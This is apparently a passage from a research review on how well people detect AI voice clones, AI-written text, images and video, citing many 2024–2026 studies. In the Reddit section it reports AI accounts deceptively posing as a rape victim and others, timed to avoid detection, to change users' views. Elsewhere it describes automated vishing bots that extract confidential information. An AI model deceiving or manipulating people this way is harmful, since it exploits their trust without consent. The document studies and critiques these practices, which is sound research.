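The radio figures assume that everyone who did not answer "human" answered "AI". With about 663 people in each group, the four-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so there may be no real difference. Radio companies deciding whether to replace announcers are obvious customers for such research, which is a reason for some caution. A bigger limitation is the firm's use of a single actor, since the result may reflect his delivery as much as it reflects AI voices. Listeners also rated the two versions almost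 equally for credibility and authenticity. The only reliable difference was that 33% found the actor funny, compared with 26% for the AI.

Both sets of clones in the table came from ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool, yet Barrington's listeners did much better than Lavan's. One likely reason is that Lavan and colleagues deliberately took out the imperfections that mark a real speaker, by removing breaths and background noise from all the recordings and using only fluently read sentences.

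Both mixtures also contained the same 40 human recordings. Listeners called 19% of these recordings AI when the synthetic voices in the mixture were generic, and 38% when the synthetic voices were clones. Lavan and colleagues suggest that people second-guess themselves when every voice is convincing, and that an obviously artificial voice makes the human voices heard with it sound more human.

### Hearing a difference without marking it

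In most tests, listeners give one verdict on each clip. Erscoi and Kinnunen instead asked 47 American listeners to mark the places that sounded artificial. Of the 20 clips, all longer than ten seconds, 5 were authentic, 5 were fully synthetic and 10 were real recordings with up to three synthetic passages spliced in. Participants played moderators on a fictional social media platform and had no time limit.

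The researchers also tried to make listeners more or less trusting. Some read that the audio came from a groundbreaking new technology, others that a hostile group was targeting the platform. Before each clip, participants saw a picture, always pleasant for some and always unpleasant for others. On a random half of the trials, a label marked the clip as coming from a verified source, whether or not the clip was genuine. None of this reliably changed how accurately people marked the clips. But all the participants had already been told to listen for artificial speech, which Erscoi and Kinnunen say probably weakened any effect of the cues.

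| Audio | Share that listeners marked as artificial |
|---|---|
| Authentic clips | 3.6% |
| Real parts of spliced clips | 11.4% |
| Synthetic parts of spliced clips | 29.3% |
| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |

Listeners marked synthetic speech more than three times as often when it was spliced into real speech than when the whole recording was synthetic. A splice lets them compare the two kinds of speech, while a fully synthetic voice is consistent throughout. They still missed most of the spliced passages.

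Erscoi and Kinnunen describe detection of the fully synthetic clips as below chance, but their scoring exaggerates the failure. Listeners could mark a stretch of audio or place a flag at a single point. A listener who believed a whole clip was fake but placed one flag was credited with marking only about half a second. The researchers also combined everyone's marks into a group verdict, which counted a clip as fully synthetic only if the marks covered more than 70% of it. None of the five fully synthetic clips reached that level, but all were classed as "partly synthetic", so the group had heard something wrong in every one.

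The ratings of sound quality are consistent with this. After each clip, participants rated the voice from −2 to +2 on qualities such as expressiveness, clarity and how mechanical it sounded. On average, spliced clips scored 0.72 points below authentic ones and fully synthetic clips 1.15 points below, even though listeners had marked little of the fully synthetic speech as fake.

Erscoi and Kinnunen take this to mean that people sense a difference but do not use it when they decide. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) fits that reading. It reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices without improving their answers. But the task may explain part of the gap, because a voice that sounds slightly mechanical throughout has no particular place to mark. Listeners may also dislike a voice without concluding that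 a computer produced it, just as viewers described in an earlier section gave lower ratings to genuine footage with a visual fault.

### Whether it is the right person

In their second test, Barrington and colleagues played 304 people two clips in a row, with different words in each, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. The table gives the result for the median listener.

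| Pair of clips | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The clones did better here than in the test of naturalness, where other listeners recognized 61% of them as AI. A voice can sound somewhat artificial and still sound like a particular person. So someone who trusts a call only because it sounds like their sister is relying on the check that a clone is most likely to pass.

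Barrington's listeners compared strangers' voices. People might be better at noticing flaws in a voice they know well, but there is little evidence on this. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice and played the clone to people who knew the professor. The listeners recognized it as a clone in only 37% of cases. The experiment used only one professor, though, and other voices may be harder to copy.

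People may not be checking the voice on a real call. *Change deafness* (Jarrett, 2011) describes telephone experiments in which Kimberly Fenn and colleagues interviewed people about their memories of smells. After the third question, another woman took over without saying so. Only 1 of 16 participants in the first experiment and 1 of 24 in the second noticed, even when later asked directly whether the voice had changed.

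When Fenn and colleagues warned people beforehand that the voice might change, 9 of 12 noticed. When a man replaced the woman, 11 of 12 noticed without a warning. Participants had also remembered something about the voices, since 74% could later tell an interviewer's voice from a stranger's. They could hear the difference but had no reason to listen for it. All the interviewers were human, so the experiments did not test synthetic speech, but they suggest that a cloned voice on the phone only needs to roughly match the real one, at least when the listener is busy answering questions.

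What a caller says can also change whose voice people think they hear. *Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity* reports experiments in which listeners heard a new speaker when a remark made more sense coming from someone else, even though the voice had not changed. The experiments did not test the reverse, but it may help an impostor. If a caller mentions a hospital appointment that only a brother would know about, the listener may hear the brother.

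### Whether to do what the caller asks

A voice that people can recognize as AI can still sound trustworthy to them. Before mentioning AI, Lavan and colleagues had listeners rate how trustworthy each voice sounded, from 0 to 100. The generic AI voices averaged 57.9 and the human voices 53.8. The same listeners later identified most of the generic voices as AI, so the cues they relied on had not made those voices sound less trustworthy.

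Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of compliance in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They gave each of 4,100 American adults one recording or transcript, usually of a scam call, made with one of six AI voice systems or a human speaker. Of these participants, 16.5% said that they would or might do what the caller asked. The figure was highest for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress, at 36.1%. It was 32.6% for a human caller asking for a donation.

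The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether they thought the voice was AI or human. The researchers' own summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that participants identified 70.3% of the AI voices. That figure overstates their ability to tell the two apart, because they recognized human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording, which puts d′ somewhere between −0.2 and 0.4. People who heard a scam script suspected AI whether the caller was AI or human. The summary also gives detection rates of 46% to 54% for people with different levels of experience with AI, which are hard to reconcile with 70.3%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

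These respondents said what they would do after a recording, with no money at stake. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray measured trust through behavior, using an investment game in which players decide how much to entrust to a partner. The partner was a voice bot, and participants trusted it more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. According to the law journal Jotwell, the clone had this effect whether or not participants knew they were dealing with a bot.

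### Calls in which people did not expect a machine

Few researchers have placed calls to people who weren't expecting a synthetic voice. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) came close to doing so in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, using a system that phones people and converses with them. Software transcribes what the person says, a language model generates a reply, and ElevenLabs software converts it to speech. The 240 participants played employees with access to an invented company's confidential information, which the bot tried to get from them.

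Of the participants who knew nothing about the risks, 77% gave away sensitive information, compared with 33% of those who received the most explicit warning about phone scams. The information was invented, so participants had nothing to lose by revealing it. Afterwards, 68% of all participants called the conversation realistic. This figure doesn't measure detection, because someone can recognize a bot and still find it realistic, and the researchers had no human caller for comparison. The difference in disclosure shows that warnings about fraud can change what people do on a call, but not that they make people better at recognizing an artificial voice.

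*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) gives indirect evidence about real calls. In this field experiment, a Chinese freight platform's voice bot contacted 11,000 truck drivers. The response rate fell by about 11% when the bot disclosed that it was a bot. Drivers who already knew this would have learned nothing new, so some drivers had probably taken it for a person or had not thought about it. We can't infer the share of unsuspecting drivers from the 11%, because many who were surprised may have responded anyway, and some who had already guessed may have found the announcement off-putting.

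People sometimes notice a synthetic voice without being prompted. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who talked for several minutes with "Daniel", who had called about selling property, before she realized he was an AI. Such stories can't show how common detection is, because people who never notice can't report the experience.

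### How a phone call affects each step

A caller's plausibility mostly affects the first step, whether the listener becomes suspicious. If the caller claims to be from the listener's own bank and makes a routine request, the listener has no obvious reason to doubt the call. An unlikely story can raise suspicion. Heiding's participants rated the AI voices as less human and less trustworthy when they delivered a scam than when they said something neutral. Because this suspicion came from the words, it would also protect people against a human scammer, but it would do little against a cloned voice making an ordinary request.

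The phone line affects the second step, noticing a cue. A traditional telephone connection carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. Barrington's recordings could hold frequencies up to about 22,000 hertz, so her listeners could hear breath sounds, sharp consonants and faint traces of synthesis that a phone would partly remove. Newer connections carry more, but often not the full range. None of these experiments tested the same voices both over a phone line and in full quality, so how much a phone line reduces detection is unknown. The browsing experiment with compressed video suggests that the reduction could be large, and that both misses and false alarms would rise.

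Doing something else while listening may impair detection of synthetic voices less than one would expect. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned while performing a light memory task, which did not generally reduce their accuracy. Watching related news footage while listening improved it. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the memory task. The task was also much easier than following an alarming story about a relative.

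A poor connection also complicates the third step, judging what a cue means. Listeners who notice a metallic tone or a delay before each answer can blame the line. They are often right, but they can also blame the line when the delay comes from a bot preparing its reply. The same cues would be harder to explain in a studio recording.

A caller who says that an account will close within the hour leaves the listener no time to listen for flaws in the voice. This urgency does the most harm by discouraging the listener from hanging up and calling back on a number already known to be genuine. Calling back shows whether the caller and the request are real, which is what matters for a bank transfer. It works just as well if the listener never suspected that the voice was synthetic.

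## AI-written text read by people who expect a human author

Readers of text have even fewer clues than listeners on the telephone, who may notice a cloned voice's metallic tone. Typed words look the same whether a person or a program wrote them. AI-written text occasionally contains an obvious slip, such as a chatbot's answer copied into a book along with the question, but anyone who reads the text through can remove such slips. When Groh and colleagues presented fabricated presidential speeches as transcripts, readers voiced suspicion of only 7.3% of them.

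Readers who suspect that a text is AI-written usually judge it by its style, how well it suits its setting, or how the supposed author normally writes. All of this evidence is indirect, because people also write vague, repetitive and overly polite prose. Many texts are also partly AI-written, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to tidy up a draft, so there may be no simple answer to who wrote them.

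### Exam answers from invented students

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading submitted answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 to the university's own psychology exams (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). They created accounts for 33 invented students and handed in 63 exam papers across five modules, alongside 1,134 papers from real students. Each paper was either four short answers of up to 200 words each or a single 1,500-word essay. Students took the exams at home with internet access, but the rules banned AI. The researchers submitted GPT-4's answers almost unchanged, and the markers did not know about the study.

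A submission counted as detected if the marker flagged it for any kind of poor academic practice or misconduct, even without mentioning AI. Markers flagged 4 of the 63 submissions, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the flags mentioned AI. All four flagged submissions were short answers, and markers flagged none of the 17 essays. With so few submissions, the underlying detection rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 15%.

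The AI papers also earned better grades. British universities sort marks into classes about ten percentage points wide, and on average the AI papers scored just over half a class higher than the students' papers. In one first-year module, the lead was almost a full class. Only 16% of student papers beat the median AI grade in their module. The AI papers did worse than the students' papers in only one module, a final-year one that included just three AI papers.

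These markers had some reason to suspect AI use. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and the department's misconduct guidance warned them about answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course, or cited sources that did not support the claims. But students are also supposed to write fluent, well-organized answers, and those working at home with their notes can do so. Markers did not know whose paper they were grading, so they could not notice that it sounded unlike the student's earlier work.

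A marker who suspects AI still has to decide whether to report it. A false accusation can seriously harm a student, and the marker has no original text to point to, as they would if the student had copied from a book. The exam software had no AI detector, though some markers later said they had compared suspicious answers with ChatGPT's or run them through online detectors. Scarfe and colleagues counted only the suspicions that markers reported, so the share of AI papers that markers suspected could be much higher than the 6% detection rate.

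The study also gives no false alarm rate, because it does not report how many of the 1,134 student papers the markers flagged. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of the real students had used AI too. A flag on a student's paper could therefore have been correct.

### AI comments in a debating forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to comment on 1,061 posts without telling anyone. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, analyzes the 478 posts that had not been deleted. Between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on the version of the system, compared with about 3% of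 comments by people.

According to the abstract, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The researchers had made the accounts harder to recognize. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best. The software then waited, typically for about 15 minutes, because an instant reply could have revealed that the account was automated. A researcher also checked every comment for harmful content and could have caught obvious chatbot phrases, so an unsupervised bot might have been easier to detect.

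The lack of complaints is weak evidence that readers believed a person had written the comments. Most people who read a forum never comment, and someone who suspects a bot can scroll on. The civility rules of r/ChangeMyView may also discourage members from accusing each other of being machines. The abstract does not say how the researchers searched for complaints or how often members accuse human commenters of using AI. If such accusations are rare anyway, their absence here means little. The deltas do not prove that readers believed the author was human either, because someone can find an argument convincing without caring who wrote it.

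The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Critics objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. According to the moderators, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

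### Messages from someone who may have used a chatbot

Even if readers don't voice suspicions, an experiment can look for them by measuring what readers think of the writer. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the group, the ChatGPT-written email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for an analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a project. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score on which 0 is about average.

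| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who had heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written every word. Reminding participants that AI might be used lowered the ratings, even though the reminder contained no information about this particular email. If they had already been considering that possibility, the reminder should have made little difference. The result supports the explanation, raised earlier for the presidential videos, that people often do not think about authenticity. However, the reminder may also have suggested that the researchers expected participants to take AI into account.

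Raising the possibility that AI wrote the email moved the average rating only about a fifth of the way from the rating for a human-written email to the rating for an AI-written one. Zhu and Molnar calculate that participants put the chance of AI at about 19%, assuming participants weighted the two ratings by probability. Participants may instead have thought AI more likely but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than being fooled. Many had reason to be more suspicious, since 46% said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

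Alex was imaginary, and no participant was actually going to hire a nanny based on the email. Participants also couldn't compare the thank-you note with a real friend's writing. The exam markers and the Reddit users had no familiar writing for comparison either. People may be better at noticing AI in messages from someone whose writing they know well, but these experiments could not test that.

### Readers who are very good at recognizing AI text

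Some people can recognize AI-written text very accurately when asked to. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and AI wrote the other half from the same headlines. After each article, readers judged whether a human or AI had written it and explained their choice in a paragraph. Nine readers received the first batch of 60 articles, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles.

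| Readers | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five who often used AI for writing | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.20 | 0.15 |
| Four who rarely or never did | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.13 | −0.11 |

The paper also gives slightly different false alarm rates, 3.3% and 52.5%, which hardly affect the comparison. The less experienced readers were close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Such overconfidence may be common. Most users surveyed for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) believed they could tell AI text from human writing, but people interviewed for the same study often struggled to do so.

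The five frequent users went on to read 240 more articles, including some by other AI models and some that the researchers had reworded or written specifically to avoid detection. Their majority verdict was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles. Their explanations mentioned these features most often:

| Feature | Share of explanations | What readers associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
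| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only… but also", and lists of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes at all |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humor |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds like the article |

The readers relied on different features, which helps explain why their majority vote was so reliable. Only one noticed that the models reused the same names for people in the articles, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of those by GPT-4o.

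Readers without this experience often relied on misleading features. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and expected people to write more correctly than machines. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found similar mistakes in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), which tested 4,600 people on short self-descriptions like those in dating and job profiles. Participants were 50–52% accurate. They associated contractions, the word "I" and mentions of family with human writers, but an AI system can easily produce all of these.

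One of the five frequent users also treated informal language, such as contractions, as a sign of a human author and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that used more of it. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI, this reader caught none. The other four still caught at least 87% of those articles, but one of them also labeled 23% of the human-written articles in that batch as AI-written.

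Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and they were not chosen at random. The researchers found one reader who was nearly perfect and then looked for four more with a similar background. All the AI articles came from models available in 2024. The readers knew they were looking for AI and were paid two dollars per article, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would notice an AI-written article during ordinary reading. In the experiment with Alex's emails, people who were more familiar with AI tools did not judge Alex significantly more harshly, so knowing about AI may not be enough to make someone suspect its use.

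### Writing that seems out of place

People who report suspected AI writing unprompted are often reacting to text that does not suit its setting. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, studied 11,882 notices that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI-generated text. About half of the notices gave a reason. The researchers also asked 74 students in Vermont what made writing seem AI-generated.

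Students most consistently described AI writing as neutral, unemotional and lacking opinions, whereas Wikipedia editors complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic. Each group associated AI with whatever broke the rules of its own setting, since people expect an encyclopedia to be neutral and a friend to have feelings. Students also disagreed with each other about whether mistakes or their absence indicated AI, and about whether its sentences would be long and flowery or short and plain.

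If a mismatch between text and setting is what makes people suspicious, AI text that suits its setting should go unnoticed. That would help explain why a formal, well-structured exam answer or a polite argument in a debating forum raised so little suspicion. It would also mean that a writer can hide AI use by asking the chatbot for the right tone, and that a person who writes in an unexpected tone may come under suspicion.

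Morgenstern and colleagues did not check whether the editors were right. Three editors placed about 70% of the notices, so the thousands of notices do not represent thousands of readers independently noticing something odd. The share of reasons that mentioned a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026, as more editors linked instead to a guide or to a noticeboard where the community discusses suspected AI text.

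### How much AI text goes undisclosed

Readers now have many chances to miss AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran about 186,000 online articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram classed 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of AI and human writing. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found no disclosure of AI use in 193.

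Pangram employees took part in the research, and the results depend on the company's detector. However, the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's launch, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the total. The researchers did not ask subscribers whether they had noticed AI-written text. Subscribers could treat factual errors as a sign of it, but they would have to check the claims to find them. In a sample of articles, 41% of the AI-generated ones contained at least one invented or incorrect claim, compared with 5% of the human-written ones.

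At the 9% rate, about 70% of the articles flagged as AI by a typical frequent user in the detection test would really involve AI. For the less experienced readers, the figure would be about 10%, hardly better than picking articles at random. Both figures assume that articles only partly written by AI are as easy to recognize as those in the test, which is probably too optimistic.

AI writing does not seem to put LinkedIn readers off. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 posts from the site with an AI detector and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in a post's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Most of this difference was linked to other features of the posts, especially greater length and fewer links. Readers may not have noticed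 the AI, or they may have noticed and not cared. A comment accusing the author of using AI would also count as engagement.

Book reviews show more directly how often readers bring up AI without being asked. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers. An AI model flagged 38 of them (4.4%) as alleging that AI had written the book, though two made no such claim. The flagged share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category. Half of the critical reviews sampled for *The ChatGPT Millionaire* made the allegation, yet the book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, so most of its readers either did not suspect AI or did not hold it against the book.

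### Accusations against human writers

Two of the Amazon reviewers almost certainly made false accusations, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. One wrote that a book "read like copied from ChatGPT", which may have been more a complaint about dull prose than a claim about who wrote the book.

These older books allow a rough estimate of how often reviewers accuse human authors. Dibia's counts imply 223 critical reviews of books published before 2023, so the two accusations amount to about 0.9%, compared with about 5% for newer books. If reviewers accuse the human authors of newer books as often as those of older ones, roughly one in six accusations against newer books could be false. The true proportion may be higher, because some reviews of the older books probably date from before ChatGPT, when nobody would have thought to make the accusation. This estimate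 is very uncertain because it is based on two reviews, but for most accusations there is no way to establish who wrote the text.

False alarms are much more common when someone asks readers to judge. In the test by Russell and colleagues, the less experienced readers labelled about half of the professionally written articles as AI-written. Even the frequent users sometimes mistook human writing for AI when it contained words such as "delve" or "crucial". Doubt about authorship can also distract people from what a text says. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with research summaries, participants who were unsure who had written a summary paid less attention to its scientific merit and started looking for robotic phrases.

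Detection software also makes mistakes, and it can misjudge some writers more often than others. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 detectors that correctly classified 96% of human-written texts, but only 76% of those machine-translated into English. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that an old OpenAI detector was more likely to flag posts from Reddit forums about autism than posts from other forums. Neither result shows that human readers have the same bias, but a teacher or editor who relies on such software would repeat its errors.

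An accusation of using AI is not always evidence that the accuser believes AI wrote the text. Morgenstern and colleagues showed their students a short conversation about ending contact with someone without explanation. One person says this is never acceptable, the other says that some situations are more complicated, and the first replies, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took the reply as a way of dismissing the other person's opinion.

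Accusations are more useful when they include evidence that others can check. Of the 36 reviews in Dibia's sample that clearly alleged AI authorship, 8 cited the style of the prose, which was the most common evidence, and 7 gave no evidence. Three questioned whether the author existed, and in one of these, the reviewer of a guide to herbs also said that its photographs showed the wrong plants. A buyer can look up the author and compare the photographs with a reliable guide without judging whether the prose sounds machine-written.

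## How fast the signs of synthetic media are disappearing, and whether training keeps up

A sign of AI stops working when new generators no longer produce it. A newer model's informal language misled one experienced reader described in the previous section, and images, voices and video can lose their signs in the same way. This loss is hard to measure because viewers change along with the generators.

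### Two ways to measure the change

Repeating a test over the years with the same fakes shows how people have changed, but not how well they detect fakes from newer generators. If researchers use current fakes each time, they can't separate the effect of better generators from the effect of what people have learned, or come to fear, since the last test. Accuracy can also change because the genuine items or the volunteers are different.

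Researchers can also measure the change by showing the same people fakes from older and newer generators in a single test. This keeps the viewers constant, but they may now recognize an old generator's style that nobody recognized when it came out. The result also depends on what the researchers asked each generator to make and which outputs they discarded. Hand-picked fakes from an old generator can fool more people than a random batch from a new one.

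### The same listening game in 2021 and 2026

Müller and Choong's listening game, described in the first section, repeated a 2021 test using the same interface and procedure. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the published accuracies.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Speech systems that made the fakes | 13 | 138 |
| Hit rate | 72.9% | 71.2% |
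| False alarm rate | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The calculated values only partly support Müller and Choong's conclusion that players are no worse at hearing the faults in synthetic speech but have come to distrust genuine recordings. If players had told the clips apart as well as in 2021 and had only lowered their threshold for saying "fake" until they called 35.9% of the genuine clips fake, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71.2%, so their sensitivity must have fallen too. With the new sensitivity and the old threshold, they would have called about 32% of the genuine clips fake. Lower sensitivity therefore accounts for roughly 5 points of the 8.6-point rise in false alarms, and greater readiness to say "fake" accounts for the rest.

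Lower sensitivity means that the fake and genuine clips of 2026 were harder to tell apart, not that people's hearing got worse. Better fakes could explain this, but so could different genuine recordings. The genuine clips in the 2026 game came from three collections, one of which first appeared in 2022. If the 2026 genuine clips sounded odder than the earlier ones, false alarms would have risen even if public trust hadn't changed.

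The choice of fakes also complicates the comparison. The game played a speech system more often if it had fooled more players so far, so the 71.2% gives more weight to those systems. The 2021 game used the same rule, but the newer one had more convincing fakes to choose from because it included 138 systems instead of 13.

Players chose to take part, and the two groups seem to have differed. In 2021, native English speakers did clearly better and older players did worse, while in 2026 neither language nor age made much difference. The 2021 players averaged about 32 rounds each, compared with 20 in 2026, and people improved with practice. In 2026, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% after the fifteenth. But the first five rounds made up about a quarter of all judgments in 2026 and a sixth in 2021, so having less practice can explain less than half a point of the fall from 72.8%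 to 68.7%.

Over about a year, members of the Reddit forum that Elmas studied also became more inclined to say "AI", but their sensitivity showed little sign of changing. Sensitivity did fall in the listening game, perhaps because the fakes changed much more over five years.

Müller and Choong also compared families of speech systems within the 2026 game. The d′ values below use the overall false alarm rate of 35.9%.

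| Source of the fake voices | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models that generate speech piece by piece | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older sequence-to-sequence systems, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching systems, which turn noise into speech | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| ASVspoof 5, a collection for testing detectors | 85.9% | 1.44 |

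The difference between commercial and flow-matching systems (0.44) is larger than the change in overall sensitivity since 2021 (0.29). If the game had used only commercial voices, the hit rate would have fallen by almost 12 points in five years, while with only flow-matching voices it would have risen by 4. Newer designs are not always harder to detect. Players caught slightly more of the output from flow-matching systems than from Tacotron 2, which came years earlier. The commercial figure is probably the most relevant to fraud victims, since anyone can use these services.

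### Image generators of 2025 and 2026

Image generators available at the same time can differ even more. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as damaged parcels, spoiled food and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-4o described each one, and six image generators made a picture from the description. The researchers used the first valid result instead of choosing the best. 136 people each judged 10 genuine and 10 synthetic pictures.

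| Source of the picture | Called synthetic | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 1.84 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 1.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 62.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 0.43 |
| Flux 2 Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | 48.5% | 0.33 |
| Genuine photographs | 35.8% | |

Participants could still distinguish Gemini 3 Pro's pictures from genuine photographs slightly, since they called 48.5% of its pictures synthetic but only 35.8% of the genuine photographs. Tan and colleagues describe the results for the hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%, but the right comparison is with the 35.8%. The figure for Hunyuan may be too high, because the researchers masked the bottom 8% of each picture to hide a watermark, and people may have noticed the altered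 format.

The two Google generators come closest to a comparison of successive versions. The hit rate was 14 points lower for Gemini 3 Pro Image than for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. However, Google built the earlier model for speed and the later one as its flagship, so the gap reflects both progress over time and the difference between a cheaper and a more expensive product.

People have found portraits from newer generators easier to detect than those from an older one. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 people judge genuine photographs and portraits made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%, with a d′ of about 2.1. In the face test described in the first section, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found a d′ of roughly zero for StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. Both teams took their genuine photographs from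 Flickr-Faces-HQ, so different real faces are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One likely reason is that this StyleGAN2 model makes only faces. Its developers trained it on that same collection of photographs, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues removed any outputs with visible distortions. ChatGPT and Imagen can draw almost anything, but their portraits often have a recognizable polish. Participants in the test by Guo and colleagues likewise found StyleGAN2 images harder to detect than those from GPT-5 or Stable Diffusion 3.5. A general-purpose generator can therefore be a great advance but still leave more signs in a close-up of a face than a specialized program five years older.

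### Video generators

The newest fake videos seem harder to detect, at least when a program generates the whole scene. The table compares the lip-synced presidential speeches from an earlier section with three tests from 2026.

| Videos | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential speeches with altered lips | 72% | 14% | 1.66 |
| Crisis events | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |
| Clips in the *Reality Perception Gap* survey | 44.5% | 33.1% | 0.30 |
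| Scenes generated from text | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |

The crisis videos come from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), in which three reviewers judged each of 17,850 videos. They could inspect a sheet of 16 still frames from each video, which few people scrolling through a feed would have. Although nine in ten of the videos were synthetic, the reviewers leaned toward answering "real". Their success varied widely between the nine sources of generated video, so the 60.3% depends on the mix of sources.

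In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 students and 13 AI specialists judged only 22 clips, so a few unusual clips could have changed the result. The text-to-video figures come from Sarfraz and colleagues, who used 18 synthetic clips, six for each generation method. Their participants caught 49% of clips made by outpainting, which extends a real video beyond its original frame. The genuine part of the picture may reassure viewers. People often mistook real nature footage for AI-generated video, while films and historical scenes were easier to judge.

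*DF26* (2026) tested videos of one person speaking to an audience or a camera, so it is the closest in subject to the presidential speeches. Seven recent generators produced the 2,420 synthetic videos, and people performed near chance. But the speakers may not have been familiar to them, whereas participants in the earlier experiment could compare the fakes with their memories of Biden and Trump.

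One recent test had a better result. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers compared pairs of clips and reliably picked out the synthetic one, most accurately when they could use visual evidence. Comparing two clips is easier than judging one, and people rarely see a genuine version next to a fake in a feed.

### Whether anyone can estimate a rate of decline

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI-generated content has become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025. It illustrates the progress with pictures that four generators, released between 2022 and 2025, made from the same request. The improvement is obvious. The accompanying results, such as listeners taking voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases, show that detection is hard, but because they are single measurements, they don't show how much harder it has become.

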